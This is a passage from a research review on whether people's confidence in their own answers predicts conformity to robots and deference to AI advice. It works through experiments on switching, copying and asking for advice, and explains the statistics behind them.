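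The same problem is clearer with the verbs. Beckner and colleagues called a verb ambiguous if English speakers use more than one past tense for it, as with "dived" and "dove". But speakers who use different forms can each feel certain of their own, as someone who has said "dove" all their life might.

Harder questions can also make people appear to conform when the robots haven't influenced them. Suppose people matching very similar lines on their own are wrong 30% of the time, and half of those errors are the line the robots choose. They will appear to conform on 15% of trials even if they ignore the robots. On easy lines, the same people will appear to conform on almost none. Researchers can correct for this by testing other people alone on the same lines, as Beckner and colleagues did, or by recording a first answer before people see the robots' answers, as Salomons and colleagues did.

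Even after that correction, ambiguity affects more than confidence. When a robot gets an easy question wrong, people can see that it is unreliable, but they may not notice the same mistake on a hard question. They may therefore conform more on hard questions partly because they trust the robot more and partly because they trust themselves less.

Shiomi and Hagita measured confidence only with a questionnaire after the task, using one rating for the whole session. Men reported more confidence in their answers than women and conformed less, which fits the hypothesis, but this difference between groups does not show that the less confident people within either group conformed more. The number of robots clearly affected conformity, with people who faced six robots giving way more, but it had almost no effect on reported confidence. At least one influence on conformity therefore does not seem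 to work through felt uncertainty.

### Self-rated knowledge and a unanimous group of bots

*Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) comes closer to measuring how people viewed their own answers. In its experiment, held in 2022, 72 people, mostly students at Heidelberg University, answered 23 general-knowledge questions and gave their opinions on six statements about economic policy. They then rated how much they knew about several subjects on a scale from 0 to 100. After seeing the answers of three bots, they answered the same questions again. The instructions made clear that these were bots, but each had a nickname and a computer-generated face. The bots were simple programs with prepared answers, not language models.

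On the knowledge questions, the average conformity score was 63.4%. The score is the percentage of differing answers that students changed to match the bots, minus the percentage of matching answers that they changed to something else. For example, a student might start with a different answer from the bots on 16 questions and adopt theirs on 12 (75%), and start with the same answer on four and abandon it on one (25%). That student would score 50%. The subtraction removes some of the changes people would have made just because they saw the question again.

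Students who said they knew more about history and geography, the subjects of most of the questions, conformed less, as did students who got more answers right the first time. Students who said they knew more about politics conformed more, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that the politics rating may reflect general confidence or a habit of giving high ratings. If it reflects general confidence, then more confident people conformed more, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts for individual answers.

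Besides adding the bots, the second round gave students 10 seconds for each question instead of 20. It also determined most of their earnings, since the researchers had presented the first round as practice. Having less time could have made students rely on the bots, and some may have taken little care over their practice answers. Every student saw the bots in the second round, so no comparison group answered twice without them.

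On the policy statements, the bots' answers were normally two steps away from the student's own on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Some students saw the bots give a more extreme version of their own view, and others saw answers closer to the opposite view. On average, students moved 22.9% of the way towards the bots' answers, with no significant difference between the two directions. This figure measures how far students moved, while the one for knowledge questions counts changed answers, so the two can't be compared directly, even though the second is almost three times as large.

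The paper gives two different accounts of how confidence relates to changes in opinion. In the introduction, the researchers write that confidence still predicted less susceptibility to the majority on policy questions. In the results, they report that self-rated knowledge did not significantly predict how far opinions moved, and they give no other rating of confidence. The number of knowledge questions a student had answered correctly did predict it. The researchers may have meant this score by "confidence", but it measures what students know, not how sure they feel. The results therefore link self-rated knowledge to conformity only on facts. Even there, students rated their knowledge of a whole subject, so the rating cannot show whether they gave way on the particular questions they doubted.

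### When the robot sounds unsure

A robot can also appear unsure. In *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025), 40 Swedish high-school students discussed eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with a robot that had an expressive, projected face. Each student gave a first answer, heard the robot's answer and four arguments for it, and then gave a final answer. The robot was right on six statements and wrong on two. Students received no feedback.

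Students switched their answer in 117 of the 139 cases (84%) where the robot disagreed with their first answer, including 34 of the 45 where the robot was wrong. The robot's arguments may be one reason the students switched even more often than people in the drone task, where Holbrook's robots gave only a verdict.

On four of the statements, González-Oliveras and colleagues varied how certain the robot seemed. To seem certain, the robot spoke faster, looked straight at the student and used phrases like "I'm convinced". To seem uncertain, it paused, tilted its head and said it might be wrong. The arguments were the same. Students switched on 94.4% of disagreements when the robot seemed certain, 82.6% when it seemed neutral and 71.4% when it seemed uncertain.

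The switching rule predicts a difference in this direction because a hesitant robot seems less likely to be right. Students can resist it more often without being surer of their own answers. An experiment that finds more switching under "uncertainty" may therefore have tested the effect of the adviser's uncertainty rather than the person's.

The percentages correspond to 17 switches out of 18, 19 out of 23 and 10 out of 14. The difference between the certain and uncertain robots was statistically significant in the researchers' model, but it is based on one refusal with the certain robot and four with the uncertain one. The robot was right on all four of these statements, so the result does not show whether a hesitant manner protects students from bad advice.

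Students' ability, measured by a circuits test their teachers had given a month earlier, made no detectable difference to how often they switched (p = 0.696). Students switched more often on harder questions, with rates of 76% on the two easiest, 84% on the four of medium difficulty and 95% on the two hardest. But the two easiest were also the only ones on which the robot was wrong, so students may have switched less there because its arguments were bad.

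Even a strong student can doubt a particular answer, so ability is not the same as confidence. The students' descriptions of themselves gave a few hints about general self-confidence. On the questions where the robot was right, those who described themselves as positive in difficult situations switched 31% less than the others, and those who thought themselves persuasive switched 28% less. Both results were borderline, and the researchers compared students on more than 20 questionnaire items, so one or two such results could easily arise by chance. In an earlier exploratory study by the same team, students who took pride in being good at maths were better at resisting a robot's wrong arguments.

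González-Oliveras and colleagues asked students only after the session how sure they had been during their disagreements with the robot. Students' recalled certainty averaged 2.97 for times the robot convinced them and 2.92 for times they convinced the robot, both close to the middle of the scale. If unsure people give way more often, the first average should have been lower. Students were recalling a whole session, and they may have remembered more doubt than they had felt about answers they gave up. That bias would have lowered the first average, yet the two are almost identical. High switch rates may have hidden a real link, however, because 27 of the 40 students gave way every time the robot disagreed with them and so had no kept answers to compare.

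## Does low confidence predict following AI advice?

People tend to follow on-screen advice from AI more often on answers they feel less sure of. The evidence is more direct than the evidence for robots because researchers have used confidence ratings given before the advice to predict who switched, which Holbrook and colleagues did not do. The strength of the link depends on whether researchers study asking for advice, accepting it or copying it.

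### Confidence and switching

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 master's students solve puzzles by picking the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. Students chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The screen showed the AI's past accuracy as about 76%, and students earned money for each right answer. Students got 37% of the puzzles right on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer.

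Students' first answers differed from the AI's on 206 trials. On these trials, students switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had rated their confidence 1, and 35.9% of the time when they had rated it 5, the highest rating.

Cohen and colleagues summarised this trend as an odds ratio of 0.58, meaning that each extra point of confidence multiplies the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A student who adopts the AI's answer 80% of the time at confidence 1 has odds of 80/20, or 4, and would adopt it 70%, 57%, 44% and 31% of the time at the next four points. Each point lowers the odds by 42%, but in this example it lowers the rate by only 10 to 14 percentage points.

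The analysis has several strengths. Students rated their confidence before they saw the advice, and the analysis included only cases where the student and the AI disagreed. The statistical model also controlled for whether the student and the AI were right, so the link between low confidence and following advice does not arise just because unsure students were wrong more often. Each half of the session ended after four disagreements, so no student had more than eight and a few people could not dominate the result.

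However, the analysis was post hoc, meaning that the researchers had not planned it. Researchers who explore their data can try many comparisons, and the effects that stand out tend to look stronger than they are. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation (p < 0.001), but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.45 to 0.75, so the student who starts at 80% could end up between 14% and 56% at the highest confidence. Even this range may be too narrow, because the usual methods for handling repeated answers tend to understate uncertainty with only 27 people. All of them were studying science or engineering subjects, and the researchers had not calculated beforehand how many people they needed.

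The model also doesn't fully separate unsure answers from unsure people. It accounts for similarity among answers from the same student, but its single figure for confidence combines differences between students with differences between one student's answers. The result supports the hypothesis more directly than the drone experiments do, but it doesn't show how much the same student's switching varies with confidence from one answer to the next. Cohen and colleagues also didn't change students' confidence to see whether their reliance changed with it.

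People may also act on doubts they haven't been asked to rate. In an experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, people made visual judgments and then received advice from another person or a computer algorithm. They reversed 29.5% of the choices that conflicted with the advice. They did so more often on difficult trials, and the odds of a reversal were about 2.7 times as high when their first choice had been wrong. They may have already doubted those choices, or the advice may have helped them notice a mistake they had felt sure about.

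### Moving further without changing sides

The link between confidence and following advice can look quite different when researchers measure how far people move their estimates instead of whether they switch answers. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely the person in each photograph was to be over 21. An AI assistant then said "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and people could revise their estimate. Confidence here is how far a person's first estimate was from 50%.

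The most confident people changed their estimates the most when the AI's advice contradicted them. Estimates of 90% or more fell from an average of 97.6% to 77.6% when the advice was "under", and estimates of 10% or less rose from an average of 2.5% to 31.8% when it was "over". Estimates just on the opposite side of 50% from the AI's advice moved by about 8 percentage points. Extreme estimates had more room to move, which explains part of the difference, but they also moved a larger share of the distance to complete agreement with the AI, roughly 20% to 30% compared with 15% for moderate estimates.

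On average, though, the surest people still leaned towards their original answer, whereas someone who moved from 55% to 47% had changed sides. A switch rate would count the unsure person as deferring and the sure person as resisting, even though the sure person moved further. (The averages may also hide some sure people who gave way completely and others who didn't move at all.)

Bayes' rule predicts the opposite pattern, with unsure people moving more than sure people. The AI was right on about 76% of the photographs. If its errors are independent of the person's, someone who is 97.6% sure should fall only to about 93% when it disagrees, while someone who is 55% sure should fall to about 28%. In the experiment, sure people moved too much by this standard and unsure people too little. One possible reason is that people chose values near the ends of the slider without meaning them precisely.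 Their first estimates were on the right side of 50% only about 62% of the time, yet estimates between 96% and 100% were the most common. People moved in the same pattern whether or not they saw the AI's accuracy figures.

### Asking for advice, accepting it and copying it

In most advice experiments, everyone sees the machine's answer, but chatbot users usually have to ask for one and can then keep as much of it as they like. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* distinguishes three outcomes of using ChatGPT: the student's final answer matches ChatGPT's, the student switches from a different answer to ChatGPT's, or the student accepts a wrong answer.

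*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* compares asking AI for advice with copying that advice. In early 2024, 200 people in the United States each planned four events: a team retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before each one, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in planning it themselves, in the AI's information for planning it, and in working with an AI on it. The researchers combined the two ratings about AI because people gave very similar answers to both. While writing each plan, participants could press a button to get one from GPT-4. Everyone who asked about the same event received the same advice, so skill at writing prompts made no difference.

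People in this experiment rated their self-confidence about one event before they had a plan, so the rating measures how well they expected to do. It is more specific than general self-confidence, but it is not quite decision confidence, because they did not yet have an answer to be sure of.

People asked for advice on 81% of the events. Of the 200 people, 126 asked every time and 16 never did. Self-confidence and confidence in the AI both had large effects on asking. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings spread around the average) in self-confidence multiplied the odds of asking by about 0.19, while the same increase in confidence in the AI multiplied them by about 5.2. For someone with an 80% chance of asking, the first change would lower the chance to about 43% and the second would raise it to about 95%. The average change across the group would be smaller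 because so many people always asked.

Confidence had much less effect on what people did with the advice once they had it. The researchers measured copying by cosine similarity, a score from 0 to 1 for how alike the person's plan and the AI's text were. The score fell by 0.03 for each additional standard deviation of self-confidence and rose by 0.02 for each additional standard deviation of confidence in the AI. Both effects were statistically significant but tiny in practice. Even people four standard deviations apart in self-confidence, such as some of the least and most confident, would differ by only 0.12. Of the plans people wrote after asking for advice, 53% scored above 0.8.

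The effect may be small partly because the analysis of copying included only events for which people had requested advice, and the people who felt surest had often not requested any. A similarity score is also a crude measure, since a person might copy the wording of a plan but change its most important step, or rewrite every sentence but keep all the ideas.

In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 146 people to receive advice on two events whether they wanted it or not, and 154 to receive none. Only 25% of the plans written with this unrequested advice had a similarity above 0.8, about half the share in the first experiment. People who choose to ask for advice seem more willing to copy it. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, such as the format of the advice and how much of it the researchers had removed, so the comparison is only approximate.

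Similarly, people who rated themselves as better at planning events in general asked for advice less often, but this rating did not predict how closely they copied it. Participants gave the rating at the end of the experiment, so their experience of the task may have influenced it. Frequent users of generative AI copied advice somewhat more closely (a correlation of 0.16) but did not ask for it more often.

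The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each AI plan. In the first experiment, the removed step appeared in 30% of the plans people wrote without advice but in 15% of those they wrote after asking for it. Self-confidence did not predict who included it. In the second experiment, more confident people included more of the removed steps, whether or not they had received advice. They may have been better planners, since they also wrote more complete plans.

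Being able to ask an AI for advice can also change how confident people say they are. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, when no money was at stake, access to AI advice nearly doubled people's average reported confidence from 29.6. Someone who was unsure enough to ask may therefore report high confidence soon afterward.

### People who think they know the subject

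General self-confidence can predict acceptance strongly even when everyone receives advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or an investment, with advice written by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants first rated their own financial skill. The researchers labelled roughly the top quarter "experts", although these people did not necessarily have any qualifications.

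On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended something other than the participant's first choice. Among people who had received advice on every decision, the self-rated experts accepted 38.2% of these recommendations and everyone else accepted 73.4%. The experts' odds of accepting were therefore just over a fifth of the others'. They were still only about a third after the researchers controlled for participants' confidence in each choice (rated from 0 to 100), response time, whether the first choice was a good one and several other factors. Confidence in individual answers therefore did not fully explain the gap.

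People can therefore resist advice because they see themselves as knowledgeable, not only because they feel sure of a particular answer. Resisting was not necessarily a mistake in this experiment, because each question had two good options. When participants had already chosen one, the AI recommended the other, so switching gained them nothing.

The size of the gap also depended on how the AI behaved. Another group used an AI that gave no advice on two of the earlier decisions, and the researchers had told this group that it would advise only when its input seemed beneficial. On the final two decisions, where both groups received the same kind of advice, the experts in this group accepted 53.3% and the others 68.1%, a gap of 15 percentage points, down from 35. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires experts because they have to weigh every recommendation against their own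 view. Experts did report less mental effort with the selective AI, but the researchers estimate that this explained only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point rise in the experts' acceptance.

In one experiment, people who said they knew a task better followed an assistant less, even though they said they trusted it more. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019), 529 people played a game in which three diners split the bill and each repeatedly chose between a cheap hotdog and an expensive lobster. An assistant called the Dining Guru recommended a dish whenever the player moved the mouse over it. Before playing, participants rated how familiar they were with similar games.

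Players who reported one standard deviation more familiarity followed the Dining Guru's advice 0.289 standard deviations less often. On average, players followed the advice in about a third of rounds, and the difference is about 7 percentage points based on the published spread. This modest effect seems to reflect self-image more than skill. Players who claimed more familiarity scored lower on a test of the game's rules, and the test score had no direct effect on whether they followed the advice.

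The result doesn't show whether these players rejected the advice or didn't look at it. Schaffer and colleagues counted a round as following the advice when the player's choice matched the assistant's latest recommendation. They did not record what the player would have chosen alone, so the measure mixes whether players asked for advice, whether they accepted it, and whether they already agreed with it. In medicine, confidence may offer some protection against harmful advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* cites a study in which people with more self-confidence followed wrong AI advice less often.

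### Confidence in oneself against confidence in the AI

Researchers disagree about whether people's confidence in themselves or in the AI matters more. In 2022, Chong and colleagues studied people who received chess moves suggested by an AI. According to the event-planning paper, whether people accepted a move depended mainly on their confidence in themselves, not in the AI. In the planning experiment, the two mattered about equally.

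*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* suggests that the difference comes from the complexity of the advice. People have little to judge an AI by when it suggests a chess move without giving reasons, but plenty when it writes a page-long plan. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by varying the complexity of the advice within one experiment. The two studies also measured different behaviour. Chong and colleagues looked at accepting a suggestion, while the large effects in the planning experiment were on asking for one. People in that experiment rated their confidence in the AI before seeing any of its advice for the event, so the complexity of the plan could not have influenced their first request.

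Other experiments suggest that beliefs about the AI matter more. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) examined when people hand a decision over to an AI altogether. Self-confidence on its own had mixed effects. Once beliefs about the AI were taken into account, more self-confident people clearly delegated less, but those beliefs still had the stronger influence. In a general-knowledge quiz with 410 people, described in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, participants reversed 58.3% of the answers that conflicted with a language model's advice. How often people took the advice correlated at 0.58 with their trust in the model on that task, so trust accounted for about a third of the differences between people. However, they rated their trust only after the quiz.

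The mixed result for delegation shows how self-confidence can matter even when a simple comparison shows no relationship. People who think highly of themselves may also think highly of the AI, as the players who claimed familiarity with the dining game did. Suppose Clara rates her own ability at 80 out of 100 and the AI's at 90, while David rates his at 50 and the AI's at 55. Clara is more self-confident, but she sees a bigger advantage in using the AI, so she may hand over more decisions. If her rating of herself rose to 95 and her rating of the AI stayed at 90, she would have a reason to make those decisions herself.

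## Which evidence shows that confidence does not track reliance?

Several experiments found no relationship between people's confidence in themselves and how much they follow a machine. Others found a relationship that looks very weak, or found that most people follow the machine even when they say they are completely certain. In most of the experiments that found no relationship, people rated their confidence only once for the whole task, so the results concern which people defer and are little evidence of which decisions they defer on.

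### No link with belief in one's own ability

In *Effects of trust and perceived self-efficacy on aided judgement*, Zijlstra and Payne (2025) had people make a series of judgements about language with help from a fictional text-editing aid. They compared how readily people accepted the aid's advice with their prior trust in similar systems and their prior perceived self-efficacy, or belief in their own ability, which is a form of general self-confidence.

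To measure acceptance, they adapted signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person tells good advice from bad) from bias (how readily they accept advice in general). Suppose an aid makes 100 suggestions and half are right. Emma accepts 45 of the right ones and 25 of the wrong ones, while Frank accepts 25 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. By the standard formula, Emma and Frank have equal sensitivity, but Emma has a much stronger bias towards accepting.

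People's bias depended on how reliable their aid was and on how much they had trusted similar systems beforehand. Zijlstra and Payne found no evidence that it depended on self-efficacy.

The timing of the self-efficacy rating does not by itself explain why it failed to predict acceptance, because trust was also measured before the task and did predict it. A stronger objection is that self-efficacy is a general belief about ability rather than confidence in a particular decision. Participants were more confident in their right responses than in their wrong ones, so their confidence varied between judgements in a way that a prior belief about ability cannot capture. The null result is therefore evidence about general self-confidence, and does not show whether the same people accepted more advice on the sentences they found doubtful.

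*Automated Assistance and Perceptions of Trust and Confidence* (2022), the doctoral thesis behind the paper, reports five related experiments in which people chose the better of two similar sentences or judged whether a single sentence was correct. Self-efficacy and trust both affected performance less than earlier literature had suggested. The thesis suggests that self-efficacy may matter more when the aid's advice is weak. This fits the switching rule, because someone who thinks an aid is nearly always right has reason to follow it whatever they think of their own grammar. But people still underused a highly reliable aid, so strong faith in the aid does not fully explain these results.

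### Testing trust against self-confidence

Researchers have tested Lee and Moray's model, which compares operators' trust with their self-confidence, since the 1990s. In an early test, Lee found that trust, self-confidence and individual biases together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in operators' use of three automatic controllers in the simulated pasteurisation plant. Another experiment with different faults gave similar results. These figures do not show how much self-confidence contributed, because some operators favoured manual or automatic control and the statistical model also used past values to predict later ones, which works well whenever people tend to keep doing what they were doing.

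Patton (2023) reviewed several later tests in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* and reported that Victor Riley in 1995 and de Vries and colleagues in 2003 both found that people were less likely to use automation when their self-confidence exceeded their trust. Both also found that people who did the task badly by hand were no more likely to use the automation. Riley found that people's self-confidence was not an accurate guide to their competence.

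Patton also describes a 2000 experiment by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh in which the automation's reliability affected trust but not self-confidence. This is consistent with the model, in which a change in trust alone can change what people do. It also shows how a study can find no link between self-confidence and reliance. If operators' self-confidence stays at 6 out of 10 while a run of faults lowers their trust from 8 to 4, under the model they should go back to manual control, but a plot of automation use against self-confidence would show no relationship.

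The clearest evidence that confidence does not track reliance comes from *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019). In the study, 80 students acted as quality inspectors. They looked at bars of different lengths and decided whether to pass a product or sort it out. After some practice, they did 60 trials alone and rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 5. They then trained with an aid that showed a green "Pass" or a red "Sort out", rated their trust in it from 1 to 5, and did 200 trials with it. Half the students had an aid that was right 90% of the time, and the other half had one that was right 70% of the time. Judging by the published sensitivity scores, students working alone were right about 81% of the time, so the 90% aid was more accurate than they were and the 70% aid was less accurate.

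Trust predicted how much students followed the green cues (a correlation of 0.31) but not the red ones. Confidence did not predict how much they followed either kind of cue or how well they performed with the aid. Students with the worse aid gave it an average trust rating of 2.5, below the average confidence rating of 3.5, so under the model they should have worked by hand. But they followed the aid to some extent and did worse than students had done alone.

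Half the students also learned after each decision whether they had been right, and they followed the aids more than the others did. This feedback raised their confidence but not their trust, although under the model, greater use requires lower confidence or higher trust. (Students rated their confidence after working with the aid, so the ratings partly reflect its help.) Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people see the arrangement as teamwork, using some of the aid's advice because it is there to help and contributing something themselves because the task is theirs.

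The missing correlation with confidence is weak evidence that confidence does not track reliance. An experiment with 80 people has a good chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.3 but will miss one of 0.2 more often than not. The ratings of work done alone also varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.7 or 0.8, so most students probably answered 3 or 4. A single rating covering 60 past decisions also cannot show which of the next 200 decisions a student felt unsure about.

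The students' use of the worse aid is harder to explain away because it does not depend on a correlation. It is evidence against the idea that people compare themselves with the machine once and then make every decision themselves or leave every decision to it, but not against the switching rule for single decisions. Someone who is right 81% of the time overall will still be only 55% or 60% sure about some products. For those products, a cue that is right 70% of the time is worth following, provided its mistakes are unrelated to the person's own. Students who followed the worse aid only in such cases would have done better than without it. Since they did worse, they probably followed it too often or on the wrong products.

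### Two newer tests of the same model

Patton replies that people differ, and that Wiczorek and Meyer's result shows only that comparing trust with self-confidence is an imperfect predictor. Patton then tested the model in new experiments, with mixed results.

In the first study, about 150 undergraduates ran a simulated warehouse. They matched package codes while watching trucks fill up, and twice chose whether to turn on an alert that told them when a truck was full. The alert was right on 13 of every 15 trucks. Students who never turned it on had rated themselves furthest above the alert, and those who turned it on both times had the smallest gap between the two ratings. This supports the model, but students gave their ratings after each choice and the trials that followed, so their choices may have influenced the ratings.

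The strict version of the model, in which people simply choose whichever they rate higher, fits the same data less well. On average, students rated their self-confidence about one point higher than their trust on a 10-point scale, which suggests that most of them should have left the alert off, but between 55% and 60% turned it on. The gap between the two ratings still helped to predict who would use the alert.

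In the second experiment, 50 people searched for one hostile ship among up to 20 on a screen and could turn on an aid that highlighted suspects. Their use of the aid had a correlation of 0.27 (p = 0.06) with the difference between their trust and self-confidence. That difference therefore accounted for about 7% of the variation in use between people, far below Lee's figures. Some participants with high trust and low self-confidence never turned the aid on, while some with low trust and high self-confidence did. An experiment of this size has only about an even chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.27, so the result does not confirm or refute the model.

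How often people used the aid was almost uncorrelated with how well they did without it (r = 0.007). The aid had raised average accuracy from 26% to 43%, so weak performers had a good reason to turn it on. Patton suggests they did not realise how much it was helping them.

Trust does not predict reliance much better than self-confidence does. Across the studies of always-present automation that Patton reviewed, the average correlation between trust and use was only 0.13, so a weak result for self-confidence does not imply that trust determines reliance instead.

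Self-confidence could also affect reliance in opposite directions, depending on how good the aid is. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* describes recent research, using more dynamic measures, that suggests more self-confident people may be better at matching their trust to what the automation can do. They would then use a good aid more than other people do and a poor aid less, so an average over both could show no difference. But Carragher et al. (2024) found evidence against this: when people matched faces with help from a simulated facial recognition system, those with greater self-confidence gained less from it.

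### A small effect among 9,000 people

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. A sample that large can reveal a relationship too weak to detect among 50 people. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They did five practice rounds, in which they learned whether each answer was right, and then ten harder rounds under time pressure. In most of the ten, they answered, received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right and described each adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

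Horowitz and Kahn measured self-confidence by the number of right answers people gave in practice. People who got none right changed their answer more than 25% of the time after advice from an AI, compared with 18% for people who got all five right. For these top scorers, the rate was about 20% with the well-tested AI and 16% with the AI still in testing. With the well-tested human analyst, people changed their answer around 24% of the time, whatever their practice score.

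The effect remained small when Horowitz and Kahn controlled for age, education and other factors. Each extra correct practice answer lowered the chance of switching after AI advice by 1.1 percentage points, or 5.5 points between the worst and best possible scores. For a single round, that corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.03.

However, nobody asked the participants how confident they felt, and the practice score is a poor substitute. The average score was 2.65 out of 5, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing between two answers. The standard deviation was 1.21, and guessing alone would produce about 1.12, so most of the differences in score were probably luck. Lucky guesses may still have made some people feel more confident, but such an indirect measure would make even a strong link between confidence and reliance look weak.

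The published rates also understate how often people switched when the adviser disagreed, because they include rounds in which the adviser agreed. Because recommendations were right or wrong at random, the adviser probably agreed in about half the rounds. If almost nobody changed their answer after agreement, the switch rate after disagreement would be roughly double the published rate, falling from about 50% for the lowest scorers to about 36% for the highest. The small effect is very unlikely to be due to chance in a sample this large, but felt confidence could still predict deference much more strongly.

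### When an odds ratio near 1 is not small

*Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids* (Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of 494 US residents who were not medical professionals. They read about a 33-year-old man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes, decided whether he should seek health care or could look after himself, and rated their certainty in that decision from 0 to 100. A mock symptom-checker app then recommended the option they had rejected and named a diagnosis to match, and 384 people (77.7%) changed their decision. It made no detectable difference whether the app's screen showed a doctor, an AI icon or just a logo.

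People's certainty had practically no relationship with how much they said they trusted the app (R² = 0.001, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This null result concerns people's attitudes, not their behavior, and the switching rule doesn't require their certainty to be related to their opinion of the machine.

Certainty did predict who followed the app. The odds ratio was 0.966 for each extra point of certainty, which looks like almost no effect because 1 would mean none at all. But a point is only a hundredth of the scale, and the effect compounds:

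10 points: 0.966¹⁰ ≈ 0.71

50 points: 0.966⁵⁰ ≈ 0.18

Suppose that 80% of people with a certainty of 70 follow the app, which is close to the overall rate. The odds ratio then implies that about 89% would follow it at a certainty of 50 and about 59% at 100. Given the statistical uncertainty, a 50-point rise in certainty could multiply the odds of following the app by anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.35, a substantial drop even at the upper end.

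By the same arithmetic, the medical trial shows a steeper effect than the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, although its odds ratio of 0.966 per point looks weaker. In the puzzle experiment, each step on a five-point scale multiplied the odds by 0.58, and one step covers a quarter of the scale. A quarter of the trial's scale is 25 points, which multiplies the odds by 0.966²⁵, or about 0.42. The comparison assumes that people use the two scales in the same way, and nobody knows whether they do.

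Certainty still left most of the variation in people's decisions unexplained (the model's McFadden R², a measure of fit, was only 0.055). One reason is that participants' ratings were fairly similar. Half rated their certainty between 60 and 81, a range over which the odds of following fall by about half, and only 12.8% rated it below 50. With more doubtful participants, the model might have fit better even if the odds ratio were the same. Each person also made only one decision, so the trial can only compare people who felt sure with others who felt less sure.

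Given this reply, the claim that confidence and reliance are only weakly linked does not hold. The trial is better evidence that certainty lowers deference than that it has no effect.

### People who were certain and switched anyway

In the same trial, 34 people rated their certainty at the maximum of 100, and 19 of them (56%) still followed the app. Kopka and colleagues had expected people who were certain to rely on themselves, and took this result as a sign of how persuasive symptom checkers can be. The group is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%, but even 40% would be a lot for people this certain.

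If these people had meant that they had no chance of being wrong, then under the switching rule they should have ignored the app, however accurate they thought it was. Perhaps few of them meant that. They rated their certainty on a scale from minimum to maximum, not as a probability. Kopka and colleagues had also chosen this case because people in an earlier test had split about evenly over it, so nobody had much reason to be completely certain. Someone who moved the slider to the end may have felt about 85% sure, and should then switch if they believe the app is right 90% of the time.

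Participants showed little sign of thinking so highly of the app. They rated their trust in it at about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and they had no record of its accuracy. But the app did give them a new possibility to consider when it named a diagnosis. Someone who had been sure that the man needed a doctor might reasonably reconsider on learning that the rash could be athlete's foot. The stakes were also low. A correct final decision earned only about 24 cents, the patient was fictitious, and seeing a doctor about athlete's foot is unnecessary but not dangerous. People might be less willing to change a confident answer if the decision were about their own chest pain.

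These replies may explain why some people switched, but they don't explain the finding away. People followed the app almost as often when it was wrong. Of the 307 who had correctly said the man could look after himself, 76.5% changed their answer, compared with 79.7% of those who had first said he needed health care. When the AI disagreed with them in a quite different task, the students in Cohen and colleagues' study also gave up more than a third of the answers they had felt surest of.

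## Does uncertainty increase deference to machines more than to people?

People may prefer machines in general without preferring them more strongly when in doubt. The hypothesis needs to be specific to machines only if low confidence increases switching more when the adviser is a machine than when it is a human. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of confidence depends on the kind of adviser.

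These invented switch rates illustrate the difference.

| Adviser | Sure answers | Unsure answers | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Machine that people prefer in general | 35% | 65% | 30 points |
| Machine that people prefer only when in doubt | 20% | 80% | 60 points |

A small interaction between doubt and type of adviser may appear when switching is measured in percentage points but vanish when it is measured in odds, or the reverse. Researchers usually analyse odds. Suppose doubt raises switching from 10% to 40% with a human adviser and from 20% to 60% with a machine. Doubt then adds 30 percentage points with the human and 40 with the machine, which is an interaction in percentage points. But it multiplies the odds of switching by six in both cases, so an analysis of odds would find no interaction.

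The switching rule predicts that a machine's advantage over a human adviser will be greatest at moderate confidence and disappear at the lowest. Someone who believes that a machine is 85% accurate and a human 70% accurate should follow either one when less than 70% sure, only the machine when between 70% and 85% sure, and neither when more than 85% sure. Doubt would favour machines more consistently if people thought that hard questions reduce other humans' accuracy more than machines'.

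### Equally accurate partners

The most direct test is in *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell about change* (Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues, 2024). Its 14 participants watched two clouds of moving dots for 1.2 seconds and judged which was moving closer to the vertical. They then said whether they were sure, saw a partner's answer, and could keep or change their own. Each person completed 576 trials in four blocks, alternating between a human and a machine partner. They believed that the human was an earlier participant and that the machine was a learning algorithm that could make mistakes. In fact, the researchers had invented both partners and programmed each to be right on 80% of hard trials, 90% of intermediate ones and 100% of easy ones.

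Participants switched their answers in 54% of disagreements with the machine and 35% of disagreements with the human. The two gave equally good answers, so the gap must come from what participants thought or felt about them.

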